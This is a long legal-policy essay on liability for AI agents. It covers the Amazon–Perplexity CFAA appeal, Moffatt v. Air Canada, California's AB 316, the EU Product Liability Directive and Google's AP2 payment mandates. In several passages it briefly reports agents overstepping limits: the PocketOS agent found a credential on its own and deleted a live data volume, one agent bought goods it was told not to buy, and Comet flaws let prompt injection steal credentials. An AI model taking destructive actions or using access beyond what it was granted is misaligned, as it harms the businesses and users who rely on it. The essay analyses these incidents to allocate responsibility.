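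He also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil suit like this one, because the statute uses the same words to define a crime.

Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason, but the reason is harder to accept here. The California statute covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers send the assistant instructions for what to do next on the site, which sounds much like causing input. Smith acknowledged that the state's definition might be broader, but he answered only that the focus was still on the person accessing the computer or causing the access, and that this person was the user.

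The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The allegation is so far unproven, but the August ruling depends on a factual premise about which computers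 contact Amazon, and it would not bind the district court if the record showed that premise to be false.

### The same purchase from a data centre

Smith limited the decision. It does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, "including tort claims" (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence). It also leaves open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might have enough control over the assistant to count as having entered Amazon's servers itself. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only what Amazon was likely to prove.

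The largest gap concerns agents that run on the provider's own computers. If a user asked Comet to buy a kettle from Amazon, it would place the order through the browser on her laptop. A cloud-hosted agent would log in to her account and place the same order through a browser on a virtual computer in the provider's data centre.

| | Comet | Cloud-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the kettle | The user | The user |
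| Whose Amazon account the agent uses | The user's | The user's |
| Where the model chooses each step | Perplexity's servers | The provider's servers |
| Which computer contacts Amazon | The user's laptop | The provider's |
| Who accesses Amazon under the CFAA | The user, on the facts before the panel | Undecided, but possibly the provider |
| What follows if Amazon has told the provider to stop | Probably nothing under the CFAA, since the provider has accessed nothing | If the provider is the accessor, *Power Ventures* probably makes its access unauthorised |

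The kettle, the price and the delivery address are the same in both columns, and the same company's model chose every click. Only the computer that contacts Amazon differs. Because of that difference, one provider is probably safe from the CFAA, a federal criminal law, while the other may have broken it, and the user may not know which kind of agent she has.

This arrangement isn't rare. In July 2025, OpenAI described its ChatGPT agent as working on "its own virtual computer". The law firm Cooley writes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the decision may give AI developers some protection. For now, that protection is much firmer for developers whose agents work through the user's browser.

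A test based on the route has some merit. A criminal law ought to have clear limits, and engineers can check which computer sent a request, whereas purposes are easy to dispute. The test would also make sense if the browser's location corresponded to something Amazon cares about, such as who holds the customer's password. It may do so in the kettle example, because the cloud-hosted browser has to be logged in somewhere outside the user's home. But a provider can store a password well or badly in either design, and the panel did not base its decision on where the passwords were.

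### Whose errand the agent is running

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Wu proposes a different test, taken from agency law, where an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal. An agent has authority to do what the principal has asked for and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. A shop assistant sent to the bank with the day's takings has authority to drive the shop's van there, but not to take it on holiday. Similarly, the 1834 English case *Joel v. Morison* held a master liable for a servant's conduct on the master's errand but not on a trip of the servant's own.

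Agency law does not treat software as an agent in this sense, because a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This doesn't decide the Perplexity case, since the user and Perplexity both use the assistant in some sense. Wu proposes asking whose errand the assistant was running. The company behind the software, rather than the software itself, can hold authority from the user or exceed it.

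Wu proposes that when an AI agent carries out a user's task, courts should presume that the agent's provider has the same authorisation as the user, wherever the software runs. The platform could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own purposes.

Suppose the user asks for coffee filters "like the last ones". The agent has to open her order history to find the size, so that access falls within her errand. If the provider has the agent copy five years of her orders to build an advertising profile, the provider has gone beyond the errand and needs Amazon's permission as well as hers. In both cases the agent uses the same account and opens some of the same pages. The main attraction of this test is that it gives the same result for Comet and the cloud-hosted agent.

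A court might even reach the same result in *Power Ventures*. Power's users agreed to the invitations, but the invitations advertised Power, so a court could find that Power was pursuing its own business. Wu does not make this argument, and it would have to account for the reward that the users also stood to gain.

Amazon's best reply is that it had specifically refused Comet access. It wrote to Perplexity and built technical blocks against Comet, and a user's consent does not obviously entitle an agent acting for her to bypass them. Wu responds by citing *Van Buren*, in which a police sergeant looked up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. On Wu's reading, Amazon's customers are likewise entitled to enter their accounts, and Amazon objects only to the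 software they use.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the sergeant used his own access himself and nobody had blocked the program he used. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether only technical limits count under the CFAA, or also limits in contracts and policies. A block aimed at Comet is a technical limit that enforces a policy, so it falls between the two.

The errand test is also difficult to apply in practice. Amazon can see which pages an agent opens but not what the user asked for, so it would have to get that evidence from the provider in litigation. Wu accepts this and expects the platform's own logs to supply a starting point. A harder case would be an agent that steers the user to a kettle that earns the provider a commission. The agent would have completed an errand for both the user and the provider, and it is unclear which one counts under the test.

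It also doesn't clearly cover an agent's mistakes. If Dana's agent had been shopping instead of clearing her calendar, and had misread "a kettle" as an order for a whole office, it would have served neither her purpose nor the provider's. Wu's exception applies only when the provider has an aim of its own, so the access would probably remain authorised. That seems right for a law against hacking, since a mistake isn't hacking, but it leaves open who must pay for the kettles.

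### A shop's right to refuse

Amazon's broader case does not depend on the CFAA. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon asserts a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in her view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

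The argument is strongest on identification, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't easily investigate a strange order or warn customers about a flaw in a particular agent. Researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found flaws in Comet between August and October 2025 that could let attackers steal credentials through prompt injection, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity told the appeal court that it had addressed such risks.

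But requiring agents to identify themselves is different from letting shops then turn them all away. Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify its assistant, because doing so would have made it easy to block. Amazon's complaint about a worse shopping experience is also less persuasive, since the customer chose to shop this way and can stop. Amazon also has its own shopping agent. Wu points to "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If an agent's visit became a federal offence whenever a website objected, Amazon would be at legal risk too.

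Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users", which leaves Amazon another way to refuse access. Amazon soon relied on those terms against Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

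According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without reading them. If both are accurate, Meta stores the credentials but keeps them from the model. That is a sensible precaution against prompt injection, but it doesn't answer an objection to Meta holding them at all. Other retailers and payment companies are trying to settle these matters by agreeing on shared protocols for shopping agents.

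### The risk to the user

The ruling protects users from one legal risk. Under Amazon's theory, Perplexity was an intruder, and anyone who used its assistant had helped it get in. Smith warned that this theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting, and he thought Congress probably had not intended that.

But treating the user as the accessor could make her liable for things the agent does without her knowledge. Suppose that while comparing prices, the agent finds a flaw in a shop's website and opens another customer's orders. The request came from the user's browser, so on the panel's reasoning she is the one who entered. Her defence, that the CFAA requires intention and she had no idea what the agent was doing, should normally succeed. But Perplexity argued on appeal that any intent the assistant might have belongs to the user, which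 would weaken that defence for its own customers. The panel did not adopt that argument, which would be harsh on a user who had only asked for a price comparison.

The contractual risk is more immediate. Amazon's terms bind its customers and allow it to close their accounts if they send agents in violation of those terms. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had done this to any Comet user, and Amazon has an obvious reason not to ban people who want to buy from it. Still, a customer has more to lose from a closed account than Perplexity does.

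Mistaken orders raise the same problem. If the agent buys 40 kettles instead of one, Amazon has a valid order from the user's account for an extra $1,170. The user may be able to return the kettles, or to claim the money from Perplexity in contract or negligence, but she would have to start that dispute herself. She could become what Porter and colleagues call a liability sink, since she wrote one sentence and Perplexity's servers directed every step after it. The panel decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but not who should pay for what the assistant did there.

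## Laws that say who must answer: California's AB 316 and the EU Product Liability Directive

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia has decided who pays when a company's chatbot misleads a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

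Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called this argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

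According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot gave him misleading information, that the airline was negligent, and that he relied on the information and lost money. The tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect a customer to check one part of a website against another. It awarded him C$812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. In June 2026 a German court rejected Google's similar argument that users could check its AI search summaries for themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

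*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that the "separate legal entity" argument was the tribunal's reading of what an Air Canada employee had said. Apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed the chatbot. The case was also easy because one company owned the website and the chatbot only produced text. That reasoning doesn't apply to the PocketOS deletion, where the agent, model and storage came from three different companies.

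### What AB 316 removes

California has made the tribunal's answer law. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under it, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that "any other person or entity" was at fault.

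In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, mentions cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm, which doesn't require tools. But the bill's wording is broad enough to cover agents, and its definition of AI includes systems whose outputs influence "physical or virtual environments".

The statute creates no new duty. California law already made people liable for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature, 2025), and a plaintiff still has to prove that lack of care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its practical effect may be narrower still, because courts might have rejected the excuse anyway. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that makes the general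 argument that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap.

The forbidden defence is hard to tell from the permitted ones. If PocketOS sued Cursor, Cursor could not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided by itself to delete the volume, but it could argue that it had tested the agent on thousands of similar repairs and never seen it search for a token. The second argument is about foreseeability, but both rely on the fact that the agent did something nobody had told it to do.

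In tort law, a superseding cause is a later event so unexpected that it relieves an earlier careless person of liability. A defendant might argue that an agent's strange decision was a superseding cause, and it is unclear whether AB 316 forbids that argument as an autonomy defence or allows it as evidence about causation. The better reading is probably that a defendant may argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that this argument is no stronger because a machine rather than a person made the choice.

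The prohibition may not apply to Railway or PocketOS. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent, so on the literal wording it could still blame what its chief executive called a "rogue customer AI". The statute restricts only defendants, so if PocketOS sued Railway, and Railway answered that PocketOS was partly at fault, the text would still let PocketOS reply that its agent had acted alone. A court would probably find neither argument persuasive, but it would need a reason other than the prohibition to reject them.

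Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that AB 316 assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. She wants lawmakers to require infrastructure for tracing agents before serious harms force courts to improvise. The matplotlib case supports her argument, since Shambaugh had nobody to sue.

### Liability without fault in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further, because victims do not have to prove that anybody was careless. They must prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive replaces a 1985 law and settles an old argument by naming software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

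The EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products from before the 9th, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May closed the gap. Software already on sale stays under the old rules until it is substantially modified, which can happen through an update or an AI system's continued learning. It is hard to say when a service that changes every week has changed enough to count as a new product.

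The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. That would probably protect the volunteers behind a framework like OpenClaw, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge that expectation by what the public at large is entitled to expect. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough. The directive's preamble also addresses the argument that AB 316 forbids. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Preambles guide judges without binding them, but the directive's articles require courts to consider a product's ability to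 keep learning.

An agent usually combines parts from several companies. If a maker builds a defective component into its product, the victim can claim from both the product's maker and the component's maker. A model that an agent calls over the internet would probably count as a component, because the agent can't work without it. Cursor and Anthropic could then both be liable for a defect in the model. Anthropic would have a defence if the defect came from Cursor's design or instructions. Railway's storage would hardly count as a component of Cursor just because the agent could reach it, since the directive's preamble excludes connections that a maker merely made technically possible.

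The defence most likely to matter for AI is that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer knew. A company whose agent deletes live data would struggle to use this defence now, because the Replit and PocketOS incidents have made the risk known.

### Evidence and presumptions

Suppose Marta, who lives in Germany, buys a newly released AI agent in January 2027 to organize the files on her laptop, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs. She does not know whether the model misinterpreted her request or the agent's software ran the wrong command.

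Under the EU directive, if a claimant presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but it can also require the maker to present its records in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. American lawyers would expect something like this, but it is a considerable change in several European countries.

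Article 10 then gives her several ways to avoid proving everything:

- If the maker withholds the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. According to the preamble, that includes lacking a log that the law required.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use has the same effect. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
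- If she has established a defect, and her loss is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes the causal link.

Another rule seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, Marta needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court then presumes it. She must argue that proof is difficult, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works. As an illustration, suppose her court normally expects about 90% confidence and her evidence gets it to 60% (courts don't use such figures). She would lose under the ordinary standard but win under this rule, unless the maker rebutted the presumption.

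She can demand her whole loss from any one of the liable companies, which then settle among themselves how much each pays. Her own carelessness may reduce the sum. A third party's wrongdoing does not, so if the agent deleted the photographs because of planted text on a web page, its maker could not subtract a share for the attacker. This is a big advantage to her in prompt injection cases, because the attacker is often impossible to find. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. No company can exclude this liability by contract.

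### Which victims and losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The rules for data are stricter than those for property. If Marta uses her laptop for both work and personal purposes, the laptop is covered, but any data she uses even partly for work are not.

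| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them | Private data |
| The same photographs, if she also uses them in her business | No | Data with a professional use |
| PocketOS's bookings | No | A company's professional data |
| The salary published in the GitHub demonstration | No | A privacy infringement |
| Damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation | No | Not one of the listed kinds of damage |
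| Forty kettles instead of one | No | Purely financial loss |

None of the incidents from matplotlib to Hugging Face would clearly have produced a claim, even if the directive had applied to them. The agents mostly harmed companies, reputations and privacy, while the directive is still modelled on laws about dangerous physical products, such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes. Even Marta may get little, because she has no material loss if she can restore the photographs from a free backup, and national law determines whether she can claim for their sentimental value.

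Contracts and national rules on fault still govern other losses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### What member states have done

A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve states had draft laws. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

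Germany has since passed its law, which it published on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had published a ministry draft, but that its government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The victim would have to use the old national law and, where possible, persuade a court to interpret it in line with the new rules.

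EU member states may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive lets them, but their laws will still differ. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the rule on claims that are difficult to prove, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

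Januschewsky, who builds his own software, thinks a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using AI internally. That is right for a tax adviser who writes letters with ChatGPT, but less certain for a company that builds its own agent, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who make a product for their own use, and first use in a business can count as putting the product into service.

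### The PocketOS deletion under both laws

PocketOS could not claim compensation under the directive even if the deletion had happened in Berlin in 2027, because the directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used for professional purposes, such as PocketOS's bookings. A tourist stranded at a rental desk that Saturday would be a natural person, but her taxi fare would be a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover on its own.

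In California, AB 316 would stop Cursor and Anthropic from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but PocketOS would still have to prove negligence. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that negligence may become the main framework for claims about agents, because it is flexible and depends on the facts. The firm also expects claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks. PocketOS could claim that Railway failed to warn it about the token's risks, and Railway would cite its manual in response.

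PocketOS might not get that far. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties who could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Courts haven't settled whether deleted data count as damaged property, which would avoid the rule.

Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous year. Many also exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, or make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. Such a credentials clause might cover even a request the agent sent with a token it had found for itself.

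In the earlier jury example, Railway's share of the loss was $36,000. If PocketOS paid Railway $200 a month and their contract capped liability at a year's fees (both terms are invented), PocketOS would recover only $2,400. California courts generally won't enforce such caps for intentional wrongdoing and are reluctant to enforce them for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. PocketOS would therefore emphasise that Railway's staff knew on 13 April that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard.

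PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic if it got the model through Cursor. In that case, no contractual liability cap would limit what PocketOS could recover from Anthropic, but PocketOS would have no contractual claim either. It would need to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care.

The rental companies could claim against PocketOS under their contracts with it. AB 316 applies most directly to PocketOS in that dispute, because PocketOS would be a defendant that used an AI. It might have to compensate its customers in full but recover only $2,400 from its supplier. If its customer contracts capped its liability, the rental companies would bear more of the loss. Either way, much of the cost would fall on businesses that had no control over the model or the API.

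### The deployer, the developer or whoever runs the model

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubt that American law covers agents that act against everyone's wishes. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued AI companies, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product law can do much of what is needed. The law professor Ryan Calo is less optimistic, because he thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers liable without proof of negligence, which is hard to provide while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

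The main argument for holding the deployer liable is that it controls how the agent is used. PocketOS chose the task, the tools and the files the agent could read, and Anthropic could not have known that one of those files contained a token. Victims can also usually identify the deployer easily, as in the Air Canada case. The main objection is that a deployer can't inspect or retrain the model. A small company that has followed every instruction may become a liability sink for errors it could not prevent, and may be unable to pay the damages.

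Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. The strongest reason to close them is that a developer can correct a model's tendency once for everyone. If 10,000 deployers would each have to spend $500 guarding against a model's habit of deleting things, and the developer could train the habit away for $1 million, doing so would save society $4 million, and liability would give the developer a reason to do it. But training cannot fix a forgotten token or an API that deletes immediately, and a developer that had to pay for those would be insuring its customers against their own carelessness. A Lawfare article adds that AI may benefit people who never pay for it, so imposing liability too readily could delay progress that society wants.

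A third proposal is strict liability, under which a party pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would place this liability on whoever runs the model. A person who runs an open model at home would be liable, and so would Google if it ran someone else's model on its own hardware. This closes the gap that open models leave, because the party running one cannot blame a distant developer. For hosted models, though, "whoever runs the model" could mean the company with the servers or the customer who started the agent, and that choice would decide whether Anthropic paid in the PocketOS case.

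Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants to change the law so that AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In a 2024 paper, he argued for strict liability for the most capable models, together with compulsory insurance. Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 a year and halves the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $50,000 a year in accident losses, so a company that takes reasonable care will pay for it. Under negligence law, the company then owes nothing if an accident still happens, so victims bear the remaining average loss of $50,000 a year, which strict liability would shift to the company.

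But a company with only $1 million cannot lose more than that, so the precaution would save it just $5,000 a year (0.5% of $1 million). The company would do better to skip it and risk bankruptcy. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would charge about $100,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it, before adding its own costs, so the precaution would again be worth buying.

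Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of AI liability campaigns but concedes that advocates have a point about a "race to the top" in safety. The more serious problem for strict liability is that insurers must be able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% one. Car insurers can do this because they have records of millions of accidents, but insurers of agents have few comparable records because companies often keep their failures private. Premiums based on guesswork would reward the wrong precautions or price small companies out. Compulsory insurance would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt.

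## Signed proof of what a user authorised: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

AB 316 and the EU directive apply after an agent has done harm, when the parties may disagree about what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to settle that in advance. Before an agent spends money, the user approves a record of what it may buy, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against that record.

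Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. The first version mainly covered purchases the user approves at checkout. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which adds purchases made while the user is absent. That month it also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The current specification is AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

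### Open and closed mandates

A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed since it was signed.

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet chosen, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase.

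| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it, and when | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The user, before leaving the agent to work alone | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits such as a price range, dates and permitted cards | The user, at the same time | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |
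| Closed Checkout Mandate | The shop's own signed checkout | The user at checkout, or the agent if the user is absent | The shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, the payee and the card | The user at checkout, or the agent if the user is absent | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

The credential provider is a company, such as a digital wallet provider, that holds the user's card details and releases them for a purchase. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software, not a language model.

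A user who is present for the purchase needs only the closed mandates. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs a checkout, and the user sees and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. A user who will be absent first approves open mandates, which name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. The agent later signs the closed mandates with that key.

Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the shop's checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket. The shop sees the products and the payment companies see the amount, and in a dispute the parties can combine the two records.

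AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two models for signing a user's authorisation. In one, the user signs with their own key and holds a credential from an issuer that the shop trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent collects the user's approval on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second model is simpler, but if the agent makes a mistake, the evidence that the user agreed comes from the company that provides the agent.

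### Shoes in the wrong width

Suppose Dana, whose agent cancelled her client meeting, asks a shopping agent on Monday for running shoes under $120 by Friday. She has worn wide fittings for years but doesn't think to mention it. The agent drafts open mandates that would let it buy one pair in her size, from a list of three models, at either of two shops, for at most $119.99, with payment by Friday. Dana reads the mandates on the trusted surface, approves them and leaves the agent to make the purchase.

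On Wednesday one of the models goes on sale for $115. The shop signs a checkout that lists the price, the size, a standard width and a no-returns policy for sale items. The agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that the amount and date are within Dana's limits and releases a payment token. The shop confirms that the product is on her list and that she allowed this shop. The shoes arrive on Thursday, and she can't get them on.

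The signed record proves that Dana set these limits and that this purchase met them. It also proves what the shop told the agent about width and returns. It doesn't prove that she meant to buy a standard width. It suggests that she never knew about the ban on returns, because only the agent signed the checkout that contained it. Every check in the protocol passed because the mistake happened during interpretation, before there was anything to sign.

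She might have caught the mistake on Monday if the screen had shown the width, but AP2 requires only an identifier and a title for each acceptable product. In the documentation's example of an open mandate, a sneaker's size appears in its identifier ("womens_9_0") but not in its title, so a trusted surface that displayed only titles would leave the size out.

Her deadline also limits only the date of payment. Version 0.2 of AP2 defines no limit on the delivery date, so shoes that arrived the following Tuesday would have met the mandate too. It defines no limit on return terms either. Developers may add new kinds of limit, but a shop whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. The shop can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This rule is safe, but until shops adopt the new limits, the user will have to approve purchases she wanted to delegate.

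A merchant can also ask for confirmation if it is unsure what the user wants, though a merchant clearing old stock has little reason to ask. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of a concert with three kinds of seat that all fit the request. The merchant can show the user all three or just sell her the cheapest.

AP2 does prevent larger mistakes. The order for 40 kettles would have failed if the user had signed a mandate for one. The PocketOS agent found a token that allowed any action in the account, whereas an agent with Dana's mandate could not have bought a television. If the shoes had cost $180 and the payment had still gone through, the record would also show which company had skipped its check.

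### Who pays for the shoes

The specification does not set who bears a loss. It is meant to give card networks evidence for their own rules, and it leaves dispute handling out of scope. Version 0.1 included a table of common disputes, described as a guide and not a contract. The table covers a wrong item that the user approved at checkout and a wrong item that breaks the user's signed limits. Neither case fits Dana's shoes, because she never saw the checkout and the agent kept to her limits.

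American law would probably leave Dana with the loss. It limits a cardholder's liability to $50 when someone uses a credit card without authority, but Dana gave her agent authority. She could dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed, but it delivered exactly what its checkout described. In most states, software agents can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Buyers also have no general right to return something bought online.

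PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Federal debit card rules cover unauthorised transfers and banking errors but not disputes about the goods, although the card networks' own rules often add some protection.

In the EU, Dana could withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whatever the shop's terms said. The shop would have to take the shoes back, though she might have to pay the return postage. The signed record would be identical in both places, so who pays depends on consumer law.

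She could instead blame the company that provides the agent. At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This was a panel remark, not a rule. Dana's agent stayed within everything she typed and signed, so the remark would help her only if "instructions" included things she took for granted.

### What card companies and lawmakers have offered

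*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard both released products in September for managing the risk from agents, and that they are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents. Knowing which agent bought the shoes would help an investigator, but it would not settle who pays for them.

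American Express has promised to cover some losses itself. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, it will in future protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. How much this protects customers depends on what counts as an error. Dana may get nothing if American Express compares the purchase with the intent it received, because her shoes match. If it considers whether a competent assistant would have checked the width, she has a decent claim.

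Shops, banks and card networks also need a common way to share what the user authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that they do not routinely exchange this information, and that EMVCo, the technical body that sets chip card standards, is drafting a framework for sharing it.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions as they happen, and would direct the government's standards agency to identify or develop standards for verifying what a user has delegated. Aashis Luitel points out in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records.

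He illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. AP2 handles this case well, because the user wouldn't have signed a mandate and a shop that required one would refuse the order. But a shop that doesn't use AP2 might accept an access token that the user approved weeks earlier.

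### The OpenAI and Stripe protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced a competing design, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, on 29 September 2025. It connects a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and pays with a Stripe token, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*. The shop remains the seller of record, meaning the business that takes the payment, fulfils the order and is responsible for refunds.

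AP2 also leaves the sale with the shop, so neither protocol makes the AI company the seller. Under either one, Dana could go back to the shop if the soles fell off her shoes, but neither gives her a claim against the shop if her agent chose the wrong pair. The protocols differ mainly in the evidence they provide. A payment token can limit how much the agent spends and where, but it doesn't record which shoes Dana was willing to accept.

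### Adoption and security

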